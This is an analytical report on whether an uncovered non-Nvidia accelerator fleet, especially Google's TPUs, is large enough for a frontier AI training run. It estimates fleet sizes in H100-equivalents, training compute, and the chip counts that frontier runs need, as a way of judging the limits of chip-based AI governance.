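# Whether a single non-Nvidia accelerator fleet is large enough for a frontier training run

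## Why does a high share of covered chips not settle the question?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. The other large families are Google's own Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend. During a training run, many thousands of these chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside a model until it does its tasks well. After training, the developer also needs accelerators to run the model whenever someone uses it, a stage called inference.

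The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A frontier training run is about as large as the largest known at the time. The largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing behind AI.

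Runs of that size need many accelerators, and only a few companies design them, so some proposals for governing AI start with the chip. A hardware governance feature is a function in a chip, or in its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it), that reports or limits where or how somebody uses the chip. Location verification is an example. In one common design, the chip holds a secret cryptographic key, and a server at a known location sends it a random number, which the chip signs with the key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the number means the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres away. A regulator could use this to check that a chip is still in the region its maker sold it to.

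Coverage is the share of the world's AI computing capacity that has a given feature. Nvidia designs about two thirds of that capacity, so if Nvidia alone adopted a feature, coverage could eventually reach about that share. If one or two other designers also adopted it, coverage might approach 90 per cent. But the remaining tenth could all belong to a single fleet. A fleet is all the accelerators of one design family, whoever owns them, and an uncovered fleet is one whose chips lack the feature. If a single uncovered fleet can host a frontier training run, a developer with access to it can train a frontier model without using any chips that have the feature.

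Whether any fleet is that large is a matter of quantities, and the quantities need a common unit.

### One unit for different chips

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a bare count of them is nearly useless. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates, converts other chips like this:

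H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

The seventh-generation TPU, or TPUv7, has about 2.3 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e. The quarterly estimates behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* include about 388,000 of the older, smaller TPU v5e for the last quarter of 2023, which equal only 77,000 H100e. On paper, one TPUv7 matches almost twelve v5es, but counting chips would give the two equal weight. Coverage here therefore means a share of H100e.

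"8-bit" refers to how many binary digits the chip uses to hold each number. Using fewer digits reduces precision but increases speed, and halving the number length usually doubles a chip's peak rate. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because, as it understands current practice, the major developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference. Another choice would usually change little, since different chips' speeds rise and fall together as the number length changes. The exception is a chip with no 8-bit mode, for which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion database on who holds the chips, substitutes the 16-bit speed. Such a chip could match an H100 at 16-bit work but count as only half an H100e, which would understate its speed by a factor of two for a developer who trains in 16 bits.

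The conversion also ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, yet each counts as one H100e. The newer B200 and B300 both count as about 2.5, although the B300 has roughly 100 gigabytes more. Memory matters because a chip has to store a model's parameters close to its arithmetic units and deliver them in time. If they arrive late, the units sit idle and the chip runs below its peak speed.

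This distortion is larger for inference than for training. Slow memory hampers inference a good deal, so the H100e tracks inference capacity poorly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which depends more on raw arithmetic and is the subject of the objection.

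Software is the harder problem, because specification sheets don't cover it. Chips need compilers, libraries of tuned routines and engineers who know their faults, and Nvidia's chips have had the most users to find those faults. A training run's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves in practice. If two fleets have the same H100e, but one runs at 40 per cent utilisation and the other at 20, the second would take twice as long to finish the same run. Epoch AI warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their real performance. An H100e figure for a non-Nvidia fleet is best read as an upper limit on what the fleet could do with software support like Nvidia's. Some fleets may come close to that limit (Google has trained its own models on TPUs for years), while others probably fall well short.

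### How much capacity exists, and of whose design

Chip designers had delivered about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Each designer's total is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates through September 2025 and the fourth-quarter figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sellers. For Amazon, the table below uses a later, lower Trainium count.

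| Designer | Delivered by end of 2025 (million H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 | 67% |
| Google (TPU) | 3.8 | 18% |
| AMD (Instinct) | 1.2 | 6% |
| Amazon (Trainium and Inferentia) | 1.1 | 6% |
| Huawei (Ascend) | 0.7 | 3% |

These shares are grouped by who designed the chips, not who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and that figure includes Nvidia chips as well as TPUs. A feature that Nvidia built into its chips would cover Google's Nvidia chips but not its TPUs.

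The figures for Nvidia are much firmer than the rest. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter, and Epoch AI divides that revenue by estimated prices to get a number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* checks the results against shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He put shipments outside China up to October 2025 at 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell. The revenue model gives 4.3 million for Hopper, 8 per cent above his figure, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, 15 per cent below it. That is respectable accuracy for an estimate built from price reports.

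Nothing similar exists for TPUs. Google does not disclose how many it has. Epoch AI infers Google's spending from remarks by Broadcom, the company that turns Google's designs into finished chips, then estimates a price per chip from production costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. Changes in these assumptions can change the result substantially. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a revision in January 2026 that raised the estimated computing capacity of all TPUs by 36 per cent but the number of chips by only 5 per cent, mainly because Epoch AI now believed that Google had switched to faster generations sooner. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million, after replacing an inference from one large Amazon site with a disclosure by Amazon itself. At about two thirds of an H100e per chip, the cut amounted to more than 0.7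 million H100e, roughly as much as the whole Ascend fleet.

So the estimates are weakest for the fleets on which the objection depends. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for TPU capacity runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. It is least confident about Trainium, for which it has only central guesses for many quarters. A conclusion that would change if a fleet were 40 per cent smaller is unreliable.

The estimates also include chips that are not yet running, because they mostly count a chip when its seller books the revenue. The immediate buyer may be a firm that assembles servers, which then have to reach a data centre and go into service. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the lag between sale and operation was one quarter, and about 12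 million if it was two.

The gap between delivered and operating capacity is wide because the stock is growing fast. The last quarter of 2025 added about 4.5 million H100e, more than a fifth of the table's total. For TPUs, a three-month delay between delivery and operation amounts to about 1 million H100e, or a quarter of the fleet. Delivered capacity is the right figure for what a fleet could do some months from now, and operating capacity is the right figure for what it can do today.

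Some smaller omissions raise Epoch AI's chip count and others lower it. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have worn out or gone out of use, though these hardly matter when the total is growing so fast. It leaves out the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. It also leaves out chips in a seller's warehouse.

The stock tripled during 2025, so a year-old total is badly out of date. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) seems to provide a newer one. It reports that more than 60 very large data centres have a capacity of about 12 million H100e, and that this was 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing in July 2026. Those figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100e, but this estimate is unreliable because some of the sites are still under construction, and capacity that does not yet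 exist cannot be a share of what is deployed.

Growth rates give a better estimate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If quarterly deliveries kept growing at that rate from the 4.5 million H100e of late 2025, the total would have reached about 33 million by the middle of 2026 and about 42 million by the end of September. This extrapolation is no substitute for a count, but it suggests that the figure of 44 million operating in July is too high, and that the stock at the end of 2026 is more than double the 20 million on which most of the detailed estimates rest.

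The split may also have shifted. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter of 2026 to about 2 million H100e, or some 800,000 chips. That is more than half of all TPU capacity delivered through the end of 2025. Shares from that date may therefore understate how much of the world's computing capacity comes from non-Nvidia chips, or at least from Google's.

### From a share to an amount

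With the unit and the stock in hand, the objection can go step by step.

1. Coverage is a share of the world's capacity.
2. A training run needs an amount: so many FLOP, and therefore so many chips for so many weeks. The amount is the same whether those chips are half of the world's stock or a hundredth of it.
3. The amount that escapes a feature is the uncovered share multiplied by the world stock. A small share of a large stock can be a lot of computing.
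4. Chips of different designs are hard to combine in one run, because they have different networks and need different software. The figure to hold against the needs of a run is therefore the size of the largest uncovered fleet.
5. If that fleet can host a frontier run, the feature does not stand between a developer and a frontier model, however many other chips carry it.

Take 90 per cent coverage of the 20 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025. Two million H100e remain. That is more than the entire AMD or Amazon fleet at the time, and about what Broadcom shipped in a single quarter of 2026. If only operating chips count, the remainder is smaller, between 1.2 and 1.6 million. It also grows with the stock: should coverage stay at 90 per cent while the stock triples, the uncovered part triples as well. (Frontier runs have grown too, so this alone does not show that evasion gets easier.)

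The fourth step makes coverage a poor guide, as two hypothetical cases based on the table show. If every designer except Google adopts a feature, and it reaches all of their chips, coverage is about 82 per cent. The 3.8 million H100e left over form one fleet, most of it held by one company. If Nvidia and Google adopt the feature but AMD, Amazon and Huawei do not, coverage rises only to 85 per cent, yet the largest uncovered fleet shrinks to about 1.2 million H100e, less than a third of its size in the first case.

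If S is the world stock of chips and c is the share covered, no uncovered fleet can be larger than (1 − c) × S. A high share settles the question once that product falls below what a frontier run needs, because the uncovered chips would then be too few regardless of how they were distributed or whether developers learned to mix designs. The coverage required depends on how much the run needs. Until coverage reaches that level, one has to look at the fleets themselves.

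The objection applies mainly to schemes meant to monitor or restrain frontier training wherever it happens. It is much weaker against location verification used to prevent smuggling. The smuggling that researchers have documented involves Nvidia chips: Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite American export controls. Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs until 2026, so few of them can have passed through resellers. A feature on Nvidia's chips alone, at 67 per cent coverage, could therefore catch most of that trade even if a large TPU fleet exists. That will change somewhat as Google sells TPUs to outside customers, of which Anthropic is the first large one.

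Even against schemes aimed at training, the steps above prove less than they seem to, because the fifth is conditional. An uncovered fleet can substitute for the covered chips only if it meets four conditions.

The fleet needs enough operating chips, at the utilisation its software allows, to finish the run in a time that a developer would accept. A fleet of any size could eventually reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but a model that takes three years to train is no longer at the frontier by the time it is finished.

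Chips can be used in the same training run only if they can be connected. Accelerators in a run exchange results continually, so designers build them into pods, groups linked by a dedicated fast network so that they work as one machine. A fleet is the total of all chips shipped, and those chips sit in many buildings in several countries. Two million H100e spread across those buildings can work as one machine only if the links between the buildings can carry the traffic.

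The owner or owners must be willing to free the chips for a single run. Large technology companies rent accelerators to customers, run their own AI products on them, and use them to choose which advertisements to show, and each of those uses earns money now. If a fleet has many owners, as AMD's does, a developer would also have to get enough of the chips under one contract.

The fleet must also fall outside other rules. "Uncovered" means only that a chip lacks a particular feature. Its owner may still have to report large training runs or admit inspectors, and a company with Google's public profile and known data centres could be easier to regulate that way than through its chips' firmware.

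## How much computing does a frontier training run need?

The number of chips a frontier training run needs depends on how much computing it uses, which developers of the largest models rarely publish. The public has to rely on outside estimates, which are often uncertain by a factor of two, and on a trend fitted to those estimates.

### The largest known runs

Epoch AI puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, almost five times as much, was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from the same month, at 2.1 × 10^26, and Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 was still the largest run of known size in July 2026.

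The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval is four to six times a year.

If Grok 4 was exactly on trend, the largest run of December 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and somebody would reach 10^28 around May 2027. But Grok 4 may have been above the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, treats 10^27 FLOP as roughly the trend value for spring 2026. From there, the trend reaches about 3 × 10^27 in December 2026 and 10^28 in autumn 2027. Either way, 10^28 FLOP is a reasonable estimate for the frontier run of 2027 if growth continues.

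But the largest run does not always produce the best model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was better at many useful tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. An uncovered fleet too small for a year's largest run might therefore still be large enough to train that year's best model. This is a reason not to treat the FLOP figures below as a minimum for reaching the frontier of ability, although Epoch AI expected the gap between the largest run and the best model's run to close as OpenAI returned to larger runs.

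### How outsiders estimate the size of a run

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, describe two methods. One counts the arithmetic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so:

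training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta reports that Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which pass each token through only some of their parameters, so only those active parameters count in the calculation.

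The other method multiplies chips by time:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At one-third utilisation, 25,000 of them would perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days.

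Both methods need facts that developers once published in their papers and now mostly withhold. When those facts are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a run's computing from its cost, and otherwise from the model's test scores. To use test scores, it fits a curve of scores against computing for models whose training computing is known, then finds the amount of computing that matches the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training computing it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

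Even that fallback doesn't work for current reasoning models. They write out long chains of working before they answer, so their scores reflect computing spent at the time of use as well as in training. Epoch AI therefore declined to estimate the training computing for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying only that each had probably passed 10^25.

Estimates for the largest runs have also changed considerably. A list that Epoch AI compiled in 2025 put Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In Epoch's later table, the Grok 3 estimate, which had been labeled "high-precision", was a quarter lower, and the GPT-4.5 estimate was more than three times as high.

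Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 rests on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Epoch AI started from what it knew of Grok 3, assumed how much xAI had scaled up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours, at a cost of about $490 million. That is equivalent to 102,500 H100s working for 100 days. To get 5 × 10^26 FLOP, xAI would have needed 57 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. xAI may have done some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the chip's peak is twice as high, or one of the figures may be wrong. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same chip-hours would yield 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

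### What is known about the runs of 2026

Developers rarely disclose how much computing their frontier training runs use. In early 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, as Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but did not say by how much.

Elon Musk has disclosed more, but only about parameters. In April 2026 he said his company was training seven models at once at its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He didn't say which model would become Grok 5, and it was still unreleased in early December.

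A model's parameter count alone doesn't determine how much computing its training run needs. Suppose the 10-trillion-parameter model is trained on 160 trillion tokens. The run takes 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP if an eighth of the parameters are active for each token, but 3.2 × 10^26 if a thirtieth are, which is less than Grok 4's training run took.

A data centre's capacity limits the size of a training run, but the limit is high. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100e. If all of it were used for one run for 100 days, at 35 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, it could do about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. However, Musk's company trains several models there, and it also supplies computing to Anthropic under an agreement covering about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs.

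All other estimates are inferred from supply. An observer estimates how many chips a laboratory has, guesses how many it would use for one run, and multiplies to get the total computing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used this method to speculate that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, and later halved the figure.

A slightly larger estimate starts from electricity. Suppose a leading laboratory had one to two gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025 and gave 300 megawatts of it to a single run. That would power about 200,000 H100s, or about 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which have about the same combined speed. Three months of 8-bit work at 40 per cent utilisation would then give 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. No laboratory has confirmed the power share, number format or utilisation assumed here. Halving the power share alone would reduce the total to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, barely above Grok 4's.

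Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in late 2025 that he did not expect a new 10^27 run until 2027. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), on whether anyone would reach 10^27 before June 2027. The question's background note says that developers often keep the size of their runs private. For 2026, 1.3 × 10^27 is therefore a plausible size for a frontier run, but the largest size supported by a direct estimate is 5 × 10^26.

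### From FLOP to chips

Turning the second estimation method round gives the number of chips a run needs:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 35 per cent utilisation it does about 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore need 167,000 H100s for 100 days. The other rows of the table change one or two of these assumptions at a time.

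| Assumptions | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 35% utilisation, 100 days | 167,000 | 435,000 | 3.3 million |
| 16-bit, 15%, 100 days | 390,000 | 1.0 million | 7.8 million |
| 16-bit, 50%, 100 days | 117,000 | 304,000 | 2.3 million |
| 16-bit, 35%, 50 days | 334,000 | 869,000 | 6.7 million |
| 16-bit, 35%, 270 days | 62,000 | 161,000 | 1.2 million |
| 8-bit, 35%, 100 days | 84,000 | 217,000 | 1.7 million |
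| 8-bit, 15%, 100 days | 195,000 | 507,000 | 3.9 million |

The calculation is for H100s, but the results can also be read in H100e for most other chips. H100e is based on the H100's 8-bit peak, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second. This is almost exactly twice the H100's 16-bit peak, so the 16-bit rows apply without adjustment to the H100e count of any chip with the same two-to-one ratio.

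The estimated computing needed for a run of a given size can vary about sixfold between reasonable sets of assumptions. That range is wider than Epoch AI's interval for the size of the whole TPU fleet, so better chip counts would do little to settle whether the fleet is large enough while the run's needs remain so uncertain.

Utilisation is the assumption that most affects a non-Nvidia fleet. The low end of 15 per cent comes from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, who assumed 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of training at two Chinese companies. They chose a low range because their calculations concern the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. Sevilla and colleagues recommended 30 per cent for language models in general. The 35 per cent figure is the top of Denain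 and Wu's range and near the bottom of Epoch AI's typical range for large runs, so it suits a fleet whose software is decent but not the best. A fleet with poor software belongs in the 15 per cent row and needs 2.3 times as many chips as at 35 per cent.

Training in 8 bits halves the requirement in theory, but the reduction is usually smaller in practice. Developers keep some steps in a longer format to preserve accuracy. A chip that does its arithmetic twice as fast also spends more of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so it achieves a smaller share of its peak speed. An H100 running at 25 per cent of its 8-bit peak does the same amount of work as one running at 50 per cent of its 16-bit peak.

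You estimated that a 10^27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 GPUs and likely more. Over 100 days, 200,000 H100s would reach 10^27 FLOP at 29 per cent utilisation in 8 bits or 58 per cent in 16 bits. The 16-bit base case gives 334,000 H100s, so You's minimum is closer to the optimistic rows of the table.

A training run like Grok 4's needs 167,000 H100e, less than 1 per cent of the 20 million that chip designers had delivered worldwide by the end of 2025. A run of 10^28 FLOP would have needed a sixth of that stock in the base case.

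### Reinforcement learning raises the requirement

The table applies a single utilisation figure to the whole run. That was reasonable when nearly all the work was pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for everything after it, known as post-training.

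Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or coding, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training spending stays at $2 million.

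Developers then scaled up RL, because it still took little computing. Epoch AI cites one estimate that the computing used for RL was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, RL that started at 1 per cent of pre-training computing would match pre-training in eight months, so Epoch AI thought in September 2025 that the growth could not last much more than another year. xAI said it had used ten times as much computing on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

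RL uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. In pre-training, a chip processes many tokens of existing text at once, so it can use each parameter many times after fetching it from memory. In RL, the model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the chips must read the active parameters again for each new token. Generating many attempts together helps, but the arithmetic units are still idle much of the time. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for RL in their main text, though the simulation in their appendix uses a lower range, centred between 1 and 10 per cent. Nobody outside the laboratories seems to have a firm number.

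With two phases, the sum becomes:

chips needed = (pre-training FLOP ÷ its utilisation + RL FLOP ÷ its utilisation) ÷ (peak FLOP per second × seconds)

If RL accounts for 1 per cent of the FLOP and runs at 10 per cent utilisation, while pre-training runs at 35 per cent, the requirement rises by 2.5 per cent. If RL accounts for half the FLOP, the requirement is 2.25 times the base case. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then need 376,000 H100s instead of 167,000, and one of 1.3 × 10^27 would need nearly a million. The result is sensitive to RL utilisation, which is the weakest of these figures. With half its FLOP in RL, the 5 × 10^26 run would need 230,000 chips at 20 per cent RL utilisation and 669,000 at 5 per cent. At 1 per cent it would need 3 million, so probably no developer spends half its FLOP that inefficiently.

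A FLOP total is therefore a poorer guide to how many chips a run needs than it was in 2023. Two runs of 10^27 FLOP could need very different numbers of chips, depending on how much of each was RL. The H100e is also a poorer measure of a fleet's capacity for RL, because RL, like inference, depends heavily on memory speed.

The total has become harder to define because developers sometimes have a large model write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI points out that it is unclear whether the larger model's training should count towards the smaller model's total. The figures here cover only the final run, not the earlier experiments, which together usually use more computing.

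### How long a run can last

A developer who is short of chips can train for longer. Epoch AI found that frontier training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

The reasoning is about what the developer gives up by starting early. Suppose a model must be ready by a fixed date, and the run keeps the chips and methods it began with. A run that lasts L years then uses technology that is L years old by the time it finishes. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result threefold each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance each year. Together, a dollar of training goes about 4.05 times as far with each year of waiting. For a fixed budget, the value of the run is proportional to

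L × 4.05^(−L)

The first factor increases with the length of the run, L, while the second decreases because a longer run uses older technology. Their product is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln(4.05), which is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch AI's central estimate, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The curve is quite flat near its peak. By the same formula, a 12-month run delivers 94 per cent of the best possible value, and an 18-month run delivers about as much as a 100-day run. The value falls below half only at two years. A developer who has to rely on a small uncovered fleet could therefore train for a year with little loss of quality, and would need only 46,000 H100e for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 119,000 for 1.3 × 10^27. The developer would release its model later, however, and in a close race between laboratories that delay could matter more than the formula implies.

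Epoch AI adds that engineers can connect new chips mid-run, which reduces the penalty for starting early. It still expected frontier runs to reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, which has limited the number of chips needed. If total FLOP grows fivefold each year, runs get 1.4 times longer and utilisation improves by 1.1 times (based on Epoch AI's small sample of 22 models), the capacity needed in H100e grows about 3.2 times a year. The world's stock of AI computing capacity has been growing at nearly the same rate, doubling every seven months. On these figures, a fleet that kept its share of the stock would have remained about as able to host a frontier run each year.

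Once run length stops growing, the same fivefold trend would require about 4.5 times as much capacity each year. The world's stock of computing capacity is unlikely to grow that fast, since the amount that designers add each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Either frontier runs will grow more slowly, or each will take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4. The trend would reach that size around the middle of 2028. Finishing the run in about 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation would take ten gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Those GPUs would have roughly as much computing power as all the AI chips in operation when Epoch AI made the calculation.

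## Are Google's TPUs enough for a frontier run?

Google's TPUs are the largest AI fleet outside Nvidia's, so the objection is strongest for them. Google began work on the chip in 2013, when it realised that using AI widely would mean doubling its number of data centres. It had the first TPUs in production by 2016, according to *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025). Cloud customers have been able to rent TPUs since 2018, but until recently the chips stayed in Google's data centres.

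Broadcom orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. As a listed company, Broadcom tells investors every quarter how much it earns from AI, and Epoch AI starts its estimate of the TPU fleet from that figure.

### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of chips

Broadcom earned $12.2 billion in revenue from AI chips in its 2024 financial year and almost exactly $20 billion in 2025. Those totals include networking chips as well as the custom accelerators that Broadcom makes for Google and others. Broadcom's executives have said that custom accelerators bring in roughly 65 to 70 per cent of this revenue, which gives $8 to 8.5 billion for 2024 and about $13 billion for 2025.

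Besides Google, Broadcom's main customer for custom accelerators in 2024 was Meta, whose spending is public because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Meta spent about $987 million, which leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google.

For 2025 Epoch AI had no such figure to subtract, so it estimated Google's TPU spending in three ways. Google's capital spending rose by about 75 per cent that year, from $52 billion to between $91 and 93 billion, and if its TPU purchases rose in proportion, they came to $12 to 13 billion. Outside estimates that Google accounts for about 90 per cent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue imply roughly $12 billion. Other analysts' models give $11 to 13 billion. The agreement is reassuring, but the first estimate could be wrong if Google shifted its spending towards buildings or networks, and the analysts behind the other two may well rely on similar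 information.

Epoch AI then needs a price for each chip, and builds one up from the cost of the parts. It adds together the silicon that does the arithmetic, the memory, the packaging that joins the two, and smaller items such as power delivery, assembly and testing. For a TPUv7 the total is $4,600 to $5,500. Broadcom's profit comes on top:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

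Epoch AI estimates that the margin is most likely 60 per cent, with a plausible range of 50 to 65. The bank UBS estimated 55 per cent, while Tan rejected a suggestion in early 2026 that the figure was only 45 to 50. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50 per cent margin and for about $14,300 at 65 per cent.

Epoch AI's median price for a TPUv7 is $12,000, with an interval of $9,800 to $14,700. The Information, a technology news outlet, also reported $12,000, and one analyst estimated $13,000. But a semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, even though its prices for three earlier TPUs closely match Epoch AI's. If that firm is right, the same money bought 50 per cent more TPUv7s than Epoch AI's median implies.

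Finally, Epoch AI has to decide which chips the money bought. The table gives its costs and median prices for the four most recent generations in the estimate. The last column, calculated from those prices and the chips' peak speeds, shows how much capacity $12 billion would buy if Google spent it all on one type.

| Chip | In production | Cost to make | Median price to Google | H100e for $12 billion |
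|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 2023 to late 2024 | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 0.9 million |
| TPU v5p | From early 2024 | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 0.9 million |
| TPU v6e | From late 2024 | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 2.7 million |
| TPUv7 | From the second half of 2025 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 2.3 million |

A v6e is nearly as fast as an H100. It is twice as fast as a v5p and costs about a third less, so the same budget buys almost three times as much computing power in v6es as in v5ps. This is how Epoch AI could raise its estimate of the fleet's capacity by 36 per cent in January 2026 while hardly changing the number of chips.

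Google doesn't publish its mix of TPU versions, so Epoch AI infers it from launch dates, industry reports and conversations with experts. Broadcom produces the small, cheap chips (v5e and v6e) as one line and the larger training chips (v5p and v7) as another. Within each line, production switches quickly from one generation to the next, so once the date of a switch is known, the mix before and after it is fairly clear.

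Each of these inputs has a range. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, each time drawing every input at random from its range, and reports the median and the interval that contains 90 per cent of the results. For TPUs delivered by the end of 2025, the median is 3.8 million H100e and the interval is 3.1 to 4.5 million, as given in the comparison of designers.

The interval is probably too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty that the modeller included. Epoch AI revised its mix in January 2026. If that revision applied evenly to the whole stock, the central figure would have been about 2.8 million without it, which is below the bottom of the current interval.

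### Which part of Google's capacity counts

Google held about 5 million H100e of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, more than any other company, but that total includes Nvidia chips, which don't count toward a non-Nvidia fleet. tbreak, a technology news site, divides Epoch AI's total into 3.8 million TPUs and 1.3 million GPUs. It presents these as numbers of chips, but they must be in H100e, because their sum matches Epoch AI's H100e figure for Google. About a quarter of Google's capacity is therefore in GPUs, mostly Nvidia's.

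Epoch AI presumes that Google owned all the TPUs in its estimate at the end of 2025, because direct sales to other firms had not yet led to deliveries. The estimate leaves out some older chips because Epoch AI tracks TPUs only from 2023 onward, but those chips were slow by current standards and would add little to the total.
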